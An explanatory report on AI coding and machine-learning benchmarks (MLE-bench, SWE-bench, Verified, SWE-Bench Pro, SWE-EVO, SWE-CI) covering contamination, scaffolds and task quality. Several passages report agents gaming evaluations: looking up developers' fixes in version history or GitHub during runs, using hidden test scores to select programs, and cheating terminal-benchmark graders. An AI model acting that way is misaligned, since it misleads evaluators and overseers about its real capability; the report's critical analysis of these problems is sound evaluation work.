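### Checks for recall and copying

Kaggle winners often publish their methods, which may be in a model's training data. Chan and colleagues tested whether this helped GPT-4o. They measured how much probability its base model gave to the text of each contest page and its most popular discussion posts, since models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. GPT-4o did no better on the contests with higher probabilities. Its medal rate also barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%, when they removed the contest names and other identifying clues from the descriptions.

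A plagiarism detector checked for direct copying by comparing each medal-winning program with up to 50 leading public solutions to the same contest. None exceeded the 60% similarity threshold for closer review. A language model that checked the agents' logs flagged some submissions, including 14.1% of o1-preview's medal winners for possible handwritten predictions. Human reviewers found that all the flags were false alarms.

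The two tests for recall covered only GPT-4o, which won few medals. A stronger model may have memorized more or may make better use of what it memorized. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a plagiarism detector is unlikely to catch an agent that reuses a winner's general strategy in new code.

A dispute in spring 2026 shows the difficulty. BenMyoung, in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, submitted scores for Cobra Agent, a system from the company Dalpha. On a task from a 2022 contest, restoring the order of shuffled parts of a programming notebook, the agent scored between 0.855 and 0.861, above the bronze threshold of 0.853. No other agent had scored above 0.836. A commenter found that Dalpha's published code shared six design choices with the contest's first-place solution. The commenter did not allege cheating and thought the language model might have learned the approach from public Kaggle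 pages. BenMyoung had said earlier that the agent did not search the web. If the commenter's explanation is right, the medal is within the rules, but it is weak evidence that the agent could work out such a method for a new problem.

### Models, scaffolds and computing power

The top score rose quickly. Clark reports 64.4% for February 2026, from a Gemini 3 model in a scaffold with search, and cites the rise as evidence that AI can do a growing share of AI research. But the scaffolds changed along with the models. The public leaderboard of Chan and colleagues, whose figures differ slightly from those in their paper, allows a few comparisons with most of the set-up unchanged.

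| What changed | What stayed the same | Medal rate before | Medal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: GPT-4o to o1-preview | AIDE, 24 hours | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Model: o1-preview to o3 with GPT-4.1 | R&D-Agent, 24 hours | 22.4% | 30.2% |
| Scaffold: MLAgentBench's to AIDE | GPT-4o, 24 hours | 1.6% | 8.6% |
| Scaffold: AIDE to R&D-Agent | o1-preview, 24 hours | 17.1% | 22.4% |
| Scaffold: Famou-Agent to Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 24 hours | 43.6% | 59.6% |
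| Time: 12 to 24 hours | PiEvolve, mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 52.0% | 61.3% |

Both better models and better scaffolds clearly helped. The most striking gain was the 16 points between the two versions of Famou-Agent, which used the same model and came eleven weeks apart. That is about a third of the total rise from 16.9% to 64.4%, but it does not establish that scaffolds caused a third of the rise, because a scaffold that helps Gemini 2.5 Pro might have done little for o1-preview. The most useful comparison missing from the leaderboard is a 2026 model run in the original AIDE.

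The effect of computing power is harder to separate. Doubling the time gave PiEvolve another 9 points, and many teams used more powerful hardware than the standard single A10 processor, since teams only have to report such differences. *Praxist* (2026) keeps its own results apart from the leaderboard because teams there followed different procedures. So when two entries differ by a few points, it is usually unclear whether the higher-scoring agent is better.

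### Agents that saw the test score

Some teams also used the hidden test scores while their agents were still working. In February 2026, hundredwz (2026) submitted a score of 62.7% in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*. A commenter pointed out that LoongFlow graded each candidate program against the real test answers and used the result to choose which programs to develop further. This is close to training on the answers, and the advantage grows with every program the agent tries. Human entrants can't do this because Kaggle reveals the private scores only after a contest ends.

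The maintainers accepted the entry and marked it on the leaderboard for known leakage. Disarray, which has the highest score at 77.8%, has the same mark. But the mark depends on teams reporting their own use of test answers, and teams do not have to publish their code. In March 2026 BenMyoung noted that even the leading entry, Famou-Agent 2.0, linked only to material about its first version. Outsiders therefore had little way to check how Famou-Agent 2.0, which scored 64.4%, had chosen its submissions.

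The maintainers also list four contests in which the files given to the agent reveal test answers. In one, the agent must predict whether people who asked strangers online for a free pizza received one, but the data includes a field for the giver's username, which gives away the answer. An agent that exploited all four flaws could gain up to 5.3 percentage points. The maintainers have put off fixing these tasks until a second version of the benchmark because changing them now would make new scores incomparable with existing ones.

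### The current figure

The official ranking is out of date because the maintainers paused new entries in April 2026. The best recent result comes from *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which reports medals in 53 of the 75 contests (70.7%) within 24 hours and 57 (76.0%) within 48. The agent keeps a list of what seems to be limiting its results, with possible remedies, and tests one change at a time. It also searches the web for suitable methods. MLE-bench allows internet access if teams disclose it, but forbids agents from looking up solutions to the contests.

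Other recent figures that look similar measure different things. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that at least one of three runs earned a medal in 72.0% of the contests. It also reports the average per run, which can be compared with the leaderboard.

warlockee (2026), in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, reports medals in 20 of the 22 easiest contests from a single run. However, the list leaves out a contest on taxi fares, in which Orze won no medal, and includes one called Spaceship Titanic that is not in the official set. On the official list, the result would be 19 of 22, or 86.4%. warlockee blames the missing taxi medal on a faulty grader, which may be right, but replacing a contest still makes the score incomparable with others.

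### How fair is the comparison with people?

Human entrants had some large advantages over agents. They often worked for weeks or months, and could usually submit up to five attempts a day and see how each scored on part of the test data. Agents in the standard set-up have one day and see no test scores. Based on working time alone, a medal is more impressive for an agent than for a person.

However, the agents can use methods and knowledge that the original entrants did not have. Two of the contests date from 2013, when today's methods for recognising sounds did not exist. In the notebook contest from 2022, Dalpha's published code used ModernBERT, a language model released after the contest had ended. Agents may also have seen the winning solutions in training. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on almost 500,000 program runs from 17 of the contests to predict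 how a new program will perform. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but it gives an agent information from earlier attempts at those contests.

Agents and people are also usually scored on different data, because the test sets were rebuilt. Chan and colleagues expect the scores to be comparable on average, which is reasonable across 75 contests but is little help in judging a medal won narrowly in any one of them.

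These differences matter when developers use medal rates to compare agents with people. *The FM Agent* (2025), on the first version of Famou-Agent, suggests that the system can exceed most human machine-learning researchers in some complex tasks. The evidence shows only that it can beat most entrants in certain contests, years later and with newer tools. Chan and colleagues are more cautious in a similar comparison. They note that o1-preview won an average of seven gold medals, while five are enough to qualify as a Kaggle Grandmaster, but they warn that MLE-bench uses slightly modified data and grading. Only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different contests, so a high medal rate does show unusual breadth. A fair test would give people and agents the same tasks and matched time limits, as METR's RE-Bench does.

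Kaggle contests also don't test whether an agent can set up a research problem. The organizers have already chosen the problem, collected and documented the data, and decided how to measure success. Chan and colleagues point out that in AI research, working these things out is often part of the job. They nevertheless wrote in 2024 that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. Agents now win medals in about 70% of the benchmark's contests within a day. This is good evidence that they can build and improve predictive models once someone has set the goal, but much weaker evidence that they can choose a worthwhile goal themselves.

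## Real bug reports: SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench asks an AI system to resolve a user's bug report or feature request from a real software project. The system succeeds if its code passes the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly from Princeton University, showed that a largely automatic process could turn the public history of software projects into thousands of such tasks.

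### From 93,000 code changes to 2,294 tasks

Each task began as a pull request, a change that a programmer proposes to a project on GitHub. The project's maintainers then merge it or turn it down. Many pull requests respond to an issue, GitHub's name for a bug report or feature request. Jimenez and colleagues started from the most downloaded Python packages of August 2023 and collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 projects. They chose popular projects because they usually have better tests and clearer rules for contributors.

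SWE-bench kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue, and it changed the project's test files. This left 11,407 pull requests. A script then separated the changes in each one. Changes to test files became the hidden tests, and the rest became the reference patch, which is the solution people had written.

For the next filter, the team worked out by hand how to install each release of each project, then ran the tests before and after applying the reference patch. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the patch and passed after it. Those tests, called fail-to-pass, check the repair itself. Tests that passed both times, called pass-to-pass, check that a repair doesn't break existing behavior. The team also dropped tasks whose tests used functions or classes introduced by the reference patch, since a solver couldn't guess their names from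 the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the original pull requests.

The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Both kinds come from the test files that the pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks code that those files don't test.

### One task, from report to verdict

One of the tasks comes from Sphinx, a program that turns comments in Python code into documentation. One of its extensions has a setting that controls how a function's parameters are laid out. A user reported that turning this setting on had no effect on the "Other Parameters" section, and included examples that reproduced the error and a snippet of the code that seemed to cause it.

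Jimenez and colleagues gave the task to SWE-Llama, an open model they had trained on 19,000 issues and fixes from other projects. The 1,558-line prompt contained the user's report, the full text of the files that the reference patch changes, and an example of a correctly formatted patch.

SWE-Llama found the right function and changed it to use the layout the user wanted, but its patch used that layout whether or not the setting was on. The developers' patch first checks the setting, as the code for ordinary parameters already did. One of the tests produces documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text. SWE-Llama's patch failed that test, so the task counted as unsolved. This seems fair, because the patch would have changed the documentation of anyone who had turned the setting off.

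### The first results

The average project in the benchmark has 438,000 lines of code, far more than a model could read at once in 2023. Jimenez and colleagues therefore used a search program to pick out files that shared words with the issue. The model read those files and wrote a patch, without running any code. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks, while ChatGPT-3.5 solved 0.17%. The team could only afford to test GPT-4 on a random quarter of the benchmark, and it solved none of those tasks.

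Finding the right code was only part of the difficulty. With room for 27,000 tokens of text (a token is a short word or part of a word), the search program found none of the relevant files in almost half of the tasks. Allowing more text brought in more of the relevant files, but Claude 2 solved fewer tasks, 1.22% with 50,000 tokens compared with 1.96% with 13,000. Even when Claude 2 received exactly the files that the developers had changed, it solved only 4.8% of tasks. Cutting those files down to the lines around the changes raised this to 5.9%.

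Formatting was another problem. Fewer than half of Claude 2's patches in the main test were well-formed enough to apply to the code.

### Commands designed for a model

Some of the same researchers then let the model explore the project on its own. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, argued that models need different tools from people. A person can skim a long printout, but a model has to process every word, and irrelevant text can lower its performance. In an ordinary Linux shell, the text window in which programmers type commands, GPT-4 Turbo wasted steps moving between folders, sometimes got pages of irrelevant search results, and had no simple way to change several lines at once.

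SWE-agent is a scaffold that adds a few simpler commands to the shell:

- The search commands list at most 50 results. If there are more, the model gets a request to search for something narrower.
- The file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time.
- The edit command replaces a range of lines and immediately displays the new version. If the edit contains a serious syntax error, SWE-agent discards it and shows the model what went wrong.

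SWE-agent also shortens old output to a single line once five newer results have come in, which leaves the model more room to work.

GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of SWE-bench with SWE-agent, up from 1.31% with the search program. To find out how much of the gain came from the new commands, Yang and colleagues used SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 bug fixes that are more self-contained. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% of these with the search program, 11.0% as an agent in an ordinary shell and 18.0% in SWE-agent. So a little over half of the improvement came from letting the model act and see the results, and the rest came from the commands. Yang and colleagues give a larger figure for the commands, 10.7 percentage points, but they compare SWE-agent, which had a worked example in its prompt, with a shell agent that had none.

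They also changed one feature at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved in SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|
| Standard | 18.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Old output kept in full | 15.0% |

Showing search results one by one, as many code editors do for people, worked worse than having no special search. The model tended to look at every result, which could use up its budget. With only 300 tasks, differences of two or three points could be due to chance, but removing the edit command reduced the number of solved tasks by 23, which is much harder to explain that way.

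Even with these tools, GPT-4 Turbo often struggled to edit code. SWE-agent rejected at least one edit in 51.7% of the model's runs on the full benchmark. Successful runs were usually short, with a median of 12 steps, and Yang and colleagues suspected that a larger budget would not have helped much. In about half of the failed runs on Lite, the model's fix was wrong or too narrow.

### A fixed procedure instead of an agent

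Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, questioned whether the model should choose its own steps at all. Agents at that time could take 30 or 40 turns on one issue, and an early mistake could mislead them for the rest of the run. Agentless instead takes every issue through the same procedure:

1. The model reads a list of the project's files and picks the most suspicious ones. A separate search adds files whose text resembles the issue.
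2. It reads an outline of the top three files, then the code of the relevant functions, and chooses the places to edit. It makes this last choice four times.
3. It writes ten patches for each of the four choices, or 40 in all.
4. It writes tests that try to reproduce the reported fault. Agentless runs these and the project's existing tests on the patches, and discards the ones that do worst.
5. Agentless submits the patch that occurs most often among those that remain.

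With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.70 per task. SWE-agent with the same model solved 18.3% and cost $2.53. Agentless beat every open-source agent in Xia and colleagues' comparison, but the best of these, AutoCodeRover-v2, solved only four fewer tasks. Some commercial systems did better, and the best solved 43.0%. These results showed that a system could compete in 2024 without letting the model plan its own work. They are weaker evidence that a fixed procedure was better, since Agentless could choose among 40 patches and SWE-agent produced only one.

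The tests that GPT-4o wrote were the least reliable part of the procedure. GPT-4o produced a test that reproduced the fault for 213 of the 300 issues, but only 94 of these tests passed when the developers' own fix was applied.

In July 2025, SWE-bench's website announced that mini-SWE-agent, an agent of about 100 lines of Python, had scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-MILE* (2026) explains that it gives the model only an ordinary shell. GPT-4 Turbo had solved 11% of SWE-bench Lite with a similar set-up. The two sets of tasks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that better models needed special commands or a fixed procedure much less.

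### How people checked the tasks

Xia and colleagues also read all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. In 4.3% of them the issue contained the exact solution, in 10.0% it lacked essential information, and in 5.0% it proposed a misleading solution. OpenAI found similar faults and worked with the SWE-bench team on a much larger review, which led to SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

One example comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function accepted an option called `copy` and then ignored it, and asked whether this was a mistake. A reasonable programmer might have made the option work. The developers decided to phase it out, and their test requires a warning with this exact text:

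```python
msg = ("'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since "
       "version 0.22. Backward compatibility for 'copy' will "
       "be removed in 0.24.")
```

The developers settled on the wording in the pull request discussion, which the model isn't given. A model could understand the problem perfectly and still have almost no chance of passing.

OpenAI recruited 93 developers who knew Python to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. The developers first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled. Three developers reviewed each task separately. They judged whether the issue gave enough information and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions, and rated the severity of each problem from 0 (none) to 3. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and dropped any task with a 2 or a 3.

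This rule is strict. If each of the three reviewers independently objected to 10% of the good tasks, together they would remove 27% of them. OpenAI acknowledges that it probably discarded some good tasks, and accepted this to be more confident about the rest.

The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Counting other serious faults, OpenAI rejected 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. It selected 500 of these, keeping as many of the longer tasks as it could and choosing the rest at random.

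Even so, few long tasks remained. The reviewers had estimated that about 22% of the 1,699 tasks, or some 377, would take an engineer more than an hour. Only 45 of these, about one in eight, are in Verified, compared with more than a third of the shorter tasks. This is probably because a larger change involves more decisions that the issue doesn't mention but the tests depend on.

### What the filtering did to GPT-4o's score

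GPT-4o in Agentless had solved 16% of the original benchmark. It solved 33.2% of Verified, although neither the model nor the procedure had changed.

The loss of long tasks explains only a small part of this increase. Even if GPT-4o had failed every task longer than an hour in the original benchmark, having fewer of them would have raised its score by less than three points. OpenAI also compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty and found that scores rose within each group, most clearly in the easier groups. One would expect this if the review had removed tasks that a good programmer could not pass.

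The reviewers' rejections did not always mean that a task was impossible. GPT-4o originally scored 16%, and it scored 33.2% on the third of tasks that survived the review. Those tasks account for only about 10.5 of the original 16 percentage points, so GPT-4o must also have passed roughly 8% of the rejected tasks.

OpenAI and SWE-bench's builders also moved the grading into containers, which are packaged environments that behave the same on any computer, because faulty installations had sometimes caused correct patches to fail.

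### Scores from 2024 to 2026

SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models, including Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). Three of the scores below come from secondary sources: a user's blog post titled *Claude 4.5 Benchmarks on Hugging Face and Industry Coding Standards*, the news site CyberInsider, and ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. The 2026 scores come from the report Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview.

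| Date | Model | Score on Verified | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | *Claude 4.5 Benchmarks on Hugging Face and Industry Coding Standards* |
| Spring 2025 | o3 | 69.1% | CyberInsider |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | Anthropic |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | ITPro |
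| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Anthropic |

The rise is far too large to be an effect of how the companies ran the test, but small differences in the table mean little. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500 tasks, while OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* reports GPT-5's score on 477 tasks that the company had checked on its own systems. Depending on how GPT-5 would have done on the other 23, its score out of 500 could be from about 71% to 76%, so its lead of 0.4 points over Opus 4.1 doesn't show which model was better. Epoch AI found it fairly common for developers to leave out tasks in this way. Epoch AI itself omits 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its systems, some because their tests need network access.

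The scaffolds changed as well. GPT-4o's score comes from Agentless, which follows a fixed procedure. Anthropic gave its Claude 4 models a shell and a file-editing tool, and dropped a planning tool it had provided for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Independent testing doesn't entirely remove this problem, since Epoch AI significantly improved its own scaffold in February 2026.

Models can also run at different levels of effort, which can affect their scores. Claude Opus 4.1 ran without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers, while Mythos Preview used its highest effort setting. According to Anthropic figures cited in *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the score of an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, at medium effort and beat it by 4.3 points at high effort.

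Finally, some scores come from one run and others from several. OpenAI ran GPT-4o once in 2024, while Anthropic averaged five runs for Mythos Preview. Averaging makes the result less dependent on luck without favouring a model.

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within 0.3 points of each other, and progress seemed to have stopped. OpenAI abandoned the benchmark that month, partly because of memorized answers. Two months later, Mythos Preview scored 13 points higher. Anthropic screened the results for memorized solutions and concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement.

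The jump surprised one reader, who wrote in a comment on *Claude Mythos system card preview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that they had expected scores to level off well below 100% and had not been sure that 93.9% was possible. Using their own method for converting Verified scores into time horizons, the reader estimated horizons at a 50% success rate of 6 hours for Opus 4.6 and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview. They had never published the method because its results depend heavily on the highest attainable score, which nobody knows. The benchmark also provides little support for a figure of 34 hours, because the reviewers estimated that more than 90% of its tasks take less than an hour.

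### What the format established, and its skews

SWE-bench showed that a software project's history can supply both realistic tasks and a way to grade them. The process needs little human work, so benchmark builders can apply it to new projects and to issues that appeared after a model's training. Others have since adapted it to private code and to languages other than Python. The review for Verified showed a drawback of using so little human work. Developers write tests to check their own solutions, and those tests can unfairly reject different ones.

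In 2023 the best model failed nearly all of these tasks, even when given the right files. By 2026 the best models could usually find the relevant code in a large project and change it so that the tests passed.

That conclusion applies to a narrow range of projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 of the 2,294 original tasks, so a system that could repair only Django could still score 37%. Django, SymPy (a program for algebra) and scikit-learn together supply 64% of the tasks. Flask, another web framework, supplies only 11 tasks. All 12 projects are also popular, well tested and written in Python, so the results may not carry over to a company's private, poorly documented code.

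The selection rules favour certain kinds of work too. Every task needs a test that fails before the change and passes after it, which excludes most work that leaves a program's behaviour the same, such as reorganizing untidy code. The early models could read only text, so they were poorly suited to requests that depend on images. Almost a third of the tasks from the plotting library Matplotlib include an image. SWE-bench Multimodal, a separate version from October 2024, focuses on issues with visual elements, and Mythos Preview scored 59% on it.

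Most of the repairs are small. The average reference patch changes 32.8 lines, but a few very large patches raise that figure, and the median patch changes about 15 lines in a single function. Verified has an even larger share of short tasks. Only 45 of its 500 tasks should take an engineer more than an hour, so a model could score 91% without solving any of those 45. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which means it solved at least about 15 of them.

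## Newer, private and longer software tasks since 2025

The solutions to SWE-bench Verified's tasks are public, and over 90% of the tasks should take an engineer less than an hour. Later benchmarks are meant to correct one or both weaknesses. Some builders keep answers out of training data by continually collecting new tasks or by using code that AI companies can't easily get or use. Others test different kinds of software work, or jobs that would take a person weeks.

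### Collecting new issues automatically

SWE-rebench, from 2025, made the SWE-bench method continuous. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that keeps extracting tasks from GitHub, so researchers can test models on fresh issues from projects outside their training set. LiveCodeBench splits its problems by date for the same reason. Le and colleagues class both SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live as "live collection".

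Lower scores on newer issues do not prove that repairs for older issues leaked into the training data. If the newer issues come from different projects, those projects may be harder to work on. Comparing old and new issues from the same project would be fairer, but even if a new issue's repair is too recent to be in the training data, the model may have read earlier versions of the project's code many times.

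Automatic collection also lowers quality. A script has to install each project and get its tests running, which often fails. Chen and colleagues automated this step for *SWE-CI* and got working environments for only 1,458 of 8,311 candidate tasks. If enough tasks remain, losing candidates does less harm than letting faulty tasks through. OpenAI had three developers read each task for SWE-bench Verified, but that is hard to do when new tasks are added continually.

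Faulty tasks also matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining failures. For example, reviewers for Terminal-Bench's *Harbor Index*, a selection of difficult tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken.

### SWE-Bench Pro: copyleft and private code

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) relied on licences and secrecy instead of dates. The benchmark, built at Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, divided into three parts.

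| Part | Tasks | Projects | Source of the code | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open projects with copyleft licences | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Other open projects with copyleft licences | Scale AI keeps the tasks private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code bought from startups | Scale AI publishes only the scores |

A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, requires people who distribute a modified version of a program to release it under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage AI companies from training on the code, but anyone can still read and copy it, so the protection depends on companies choosing to leave it out of their training data. The commercial code is much better protected because it was never public.

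The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are also larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 need a change of only one or two lines. The reference patches in SWE-Bench Pro change an average of 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, and every patch changes at least ten lines. Each project supplies at most about 100 tasks, so no single project can dominate the score as Django did in SWE-bench.

OpenAI had discarded vague issues, whereas Deng and colleagues had people rewrite them and add a list of requirements. One task comes from Open Library, a website that aims to have a page for every published book. The agent must make the site use Google Books as a fallback when its other sources lack information about a book. The requirements add that a new function must be named `stage_from_google_books`, and that the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns more than one match.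 The hidden tests can check such details fairly only if the agent knows about them.

Removing the requirements and the list of function names cut GPT-5's score from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. That probably explains a large part of it, but the requirements also provide information that a programmer would normally have to work out. In the Open Library task, they list four files to change and describe how the parts should work together.

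### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

OpenAI reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. GPT-5 achieved the first score at medium effort, with a limit of 50 turns and $2. It scored 25.9% at high effort under the same limits, and 41.8% on the benchmark's leaderboard, where the standard runs allow 250 turns and have no cost limit. So GPT-5 could have achieved about a third of the 57-point rise with more effort and looser limits.

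Part of the remaining rise probably came from scaffolds, since companies usually run these tests with scaffolds they have tuned themselves. The closest figure to 80.3% in Morph's list of model makers' own results is 80.0%, for Claude Fable 5. Scale's leaderboard uses more uniform scaffolds, and its best result was 61.5% in October 2026, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. But that leaderboard has no entry for Fable 5 or for Claude Opus 5.5, which reached 89.9% in Anthropic's own test, so the gap reflects missing models as well as different scaffolds.

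The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, separated the two effects for a few models in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It ran them in Terminus-2, a simple scaffold that offers only a command line, and also ran the OpenAI models in OpenAI's Codex.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Maker's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
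| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

The smaller OpenAI models gained 12 to 15 points from Codex, while the largest gained only 4. The Claude models did about as well in the plain scaffold as in Anthropic's own tests. A ranking of these models would therefore depend on the scaffold, even with the same tasks and graders.

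CAIS also found that agents could look up the answers during a run. The workspaces included the project's full version history, and agents with a command line could search it for the developers' later fix or download the fixed code from GitHub. Careful licensing doesn't prevent this. Morph cites a user's report from March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the answer in 21% of 100 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold behind the top entries on Scale's leaderboard. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub before its recorded runs. Scale hasn't said publicly whether its own runs used a corrected version.

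### Public and private scores

Scores are lower on the commercial code. Morph took the figures below from Scale's two leaderboards in September 2026. They cover the four models that were run with mini-SWE-agent on the private tasks.

| Model | Public tasks | Commercial tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 points |
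| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 points |

The startups' code may be harder to work with, so these differences do not measure contamination. A much larger loss for one model than for another on the same tasks would be stronger evidence. GPT-5.4 lost 10.9 points more than Opus 4.6, but the margins of error on the four scores combine to about 10 points, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 had an unfair advantage on the public tasks.

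Some older comparisons appear to show a much larger gap between public and private scores. Morph lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on the public tasks and 9.1% on the private ones. But the private score comes from the original paper and probably from a run with the 50-turn limit, under which Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% on the public tasks.

The 858 held-out tasks would give a better comparison, because they come from the same kind of project as the public ones. If a model did much worse on them, contamination would be a likely cause. Scale Labs is keeping the held-out tasks for internal use and does not plan to include the results on its public leaderboards.

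Licences and secrecy do not prevent faulty tasks, which OpenAI's audit found in large numbers. Scale released a second version of the benchmark, with 642 public tasks, on 22 September 2026. Morph reports that agents work on the tasks offline and that Scale's reference patches pass all of them. The passing patches show that the tasks can be solved, but not that the tests accept other correct solutions. Scores on the two versions are not comparable.

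Another way to protect the answers is to write new tasks. DeepSWE, which *SWE-at-Scale* also describes, has 113 original tasks set in 91 open-source projects. Its builders wrote the solutions themselves and did not add them to the projects, so the solutions do not appear in the public history. OpenAI now recommends a similar approach, in which experienced developers design tasks specifically for testing models. Writing new tasks takes far more skilled labor than collecting old fixes.

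### Freelance jobs and the command line

SWE-Lancer, from 2025, uses real freelance programming jobs and their prices to test whether models could earn $1 million. Scoring in dollars gives larger jobs more weight, whereas SWE-bench counts a one-line repair and a 200-line feature equally. Prices are only a rough guide to difficulty, though, because they also depend on the client's budget and the urgency of the work.

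Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line work. According to *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), it has 89 tasks, and its grader inspects the state in which the agent leaves the machine. A task can therefore end in something other than a patch, such as a running server. Top agents finish most of the tasks within an hour. Graders of this kind can be easy to fool. *SWE-Marathon* cites a finding that agents could cheat the grader in more than 15% of the tasks across five major terminal benchmarks.

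According to *SWE-at-Scale*, the 170 tasks in SWE-Bench ProMax require reorganizing large amounts of code without changing the program's behavior. SWE-bench's selection rules mostly excluded this kind of work.

### From one release to the next

In SWE-EVO, the agent receives a project at one release and must produce the changes for the next. Le and colleagues give the agent the release notes, with the text of any linked issues and pull requests, and block internet access. The 48 tasks come from seven Python projects. On average, the projects' developers changed 610 lines per task, and the grader runs 874 tests per task.

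GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9% of SWE-EVO. The SWE-EVO paper's abstract gives GPT-5.4's 25% as the best result, but its results table shows that GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, solved 39.6% (19 tasks) in the SWE-agent scaffold. In the OpenHands scaffold, GLM-4.7 solved 4.2% (two tasks). Le and colleagues attribute this difference to the scaffold. It is too large to be luck, but a technical fault in the OpenHands runs seems possible, because scores for models from other companies differed by less than nine points between the scaffolds.

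Because one failed test among hundreds fails a task, Le and colleagues also report a fix rate, the share of fail-to-pass tests that the agent's version passes. For example, an agent that passes 60 of 80 such tests gets 75%. The rate drops to zero if the agent breaks any test that passed before.

About 64% of the tasks were not solved by any combination of model and scaffold. These tasks combined 14.8 pull requests on average, compared with 1.7 for the easiest group. Larger releases are probably harder, but unfair tests would produce the same pattern, because each extra change is another chance for a hidden test to require something the release notes don't mention.

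### Twenty rounds of changes

*SWE-CI*, by Chen and colleagues, requires agents to build on their own earlier code changes. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a Python project and targets a later version, on average 71 saved changes ahead. In each round, one agent, the Architect, studies the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements. A second agent, the Programmer, then changes the code based on those requirements rather than directly on the list of failing tests.

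After each round, the score compares the number of tests that pass now, n, with the number at the start, n₀, and in the developers' later version, n*:

a = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀) if n is at least n₀

a = (n − n₀) / n₀ if n is below n₀

Suppose the old version passes 60 tests and the target version passes 100. An agent that raises the count to 90 scores 30/40, or 0.75, and one that lowers it to 45 scores −15/60, or −0.25.

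The final score, called EvoScore, is a weighted average of the scores for all N rounds:

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺaₙ) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ), where aₙ is the score in the last round

If γ is above 1, later rounds count more. An agent that scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in three rounds has the same average as one that scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, but with γ = 2 the first gets 0.63 and the second 0.37. By Chen and colleagues' reasoning, the first agent has probably written more maintainable code.

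EvoScore measures maintainability only indirectly. An agent can also finish well because it started slowly. Because the same model normally fills both roles, a poor result may come from its work as the Architect.

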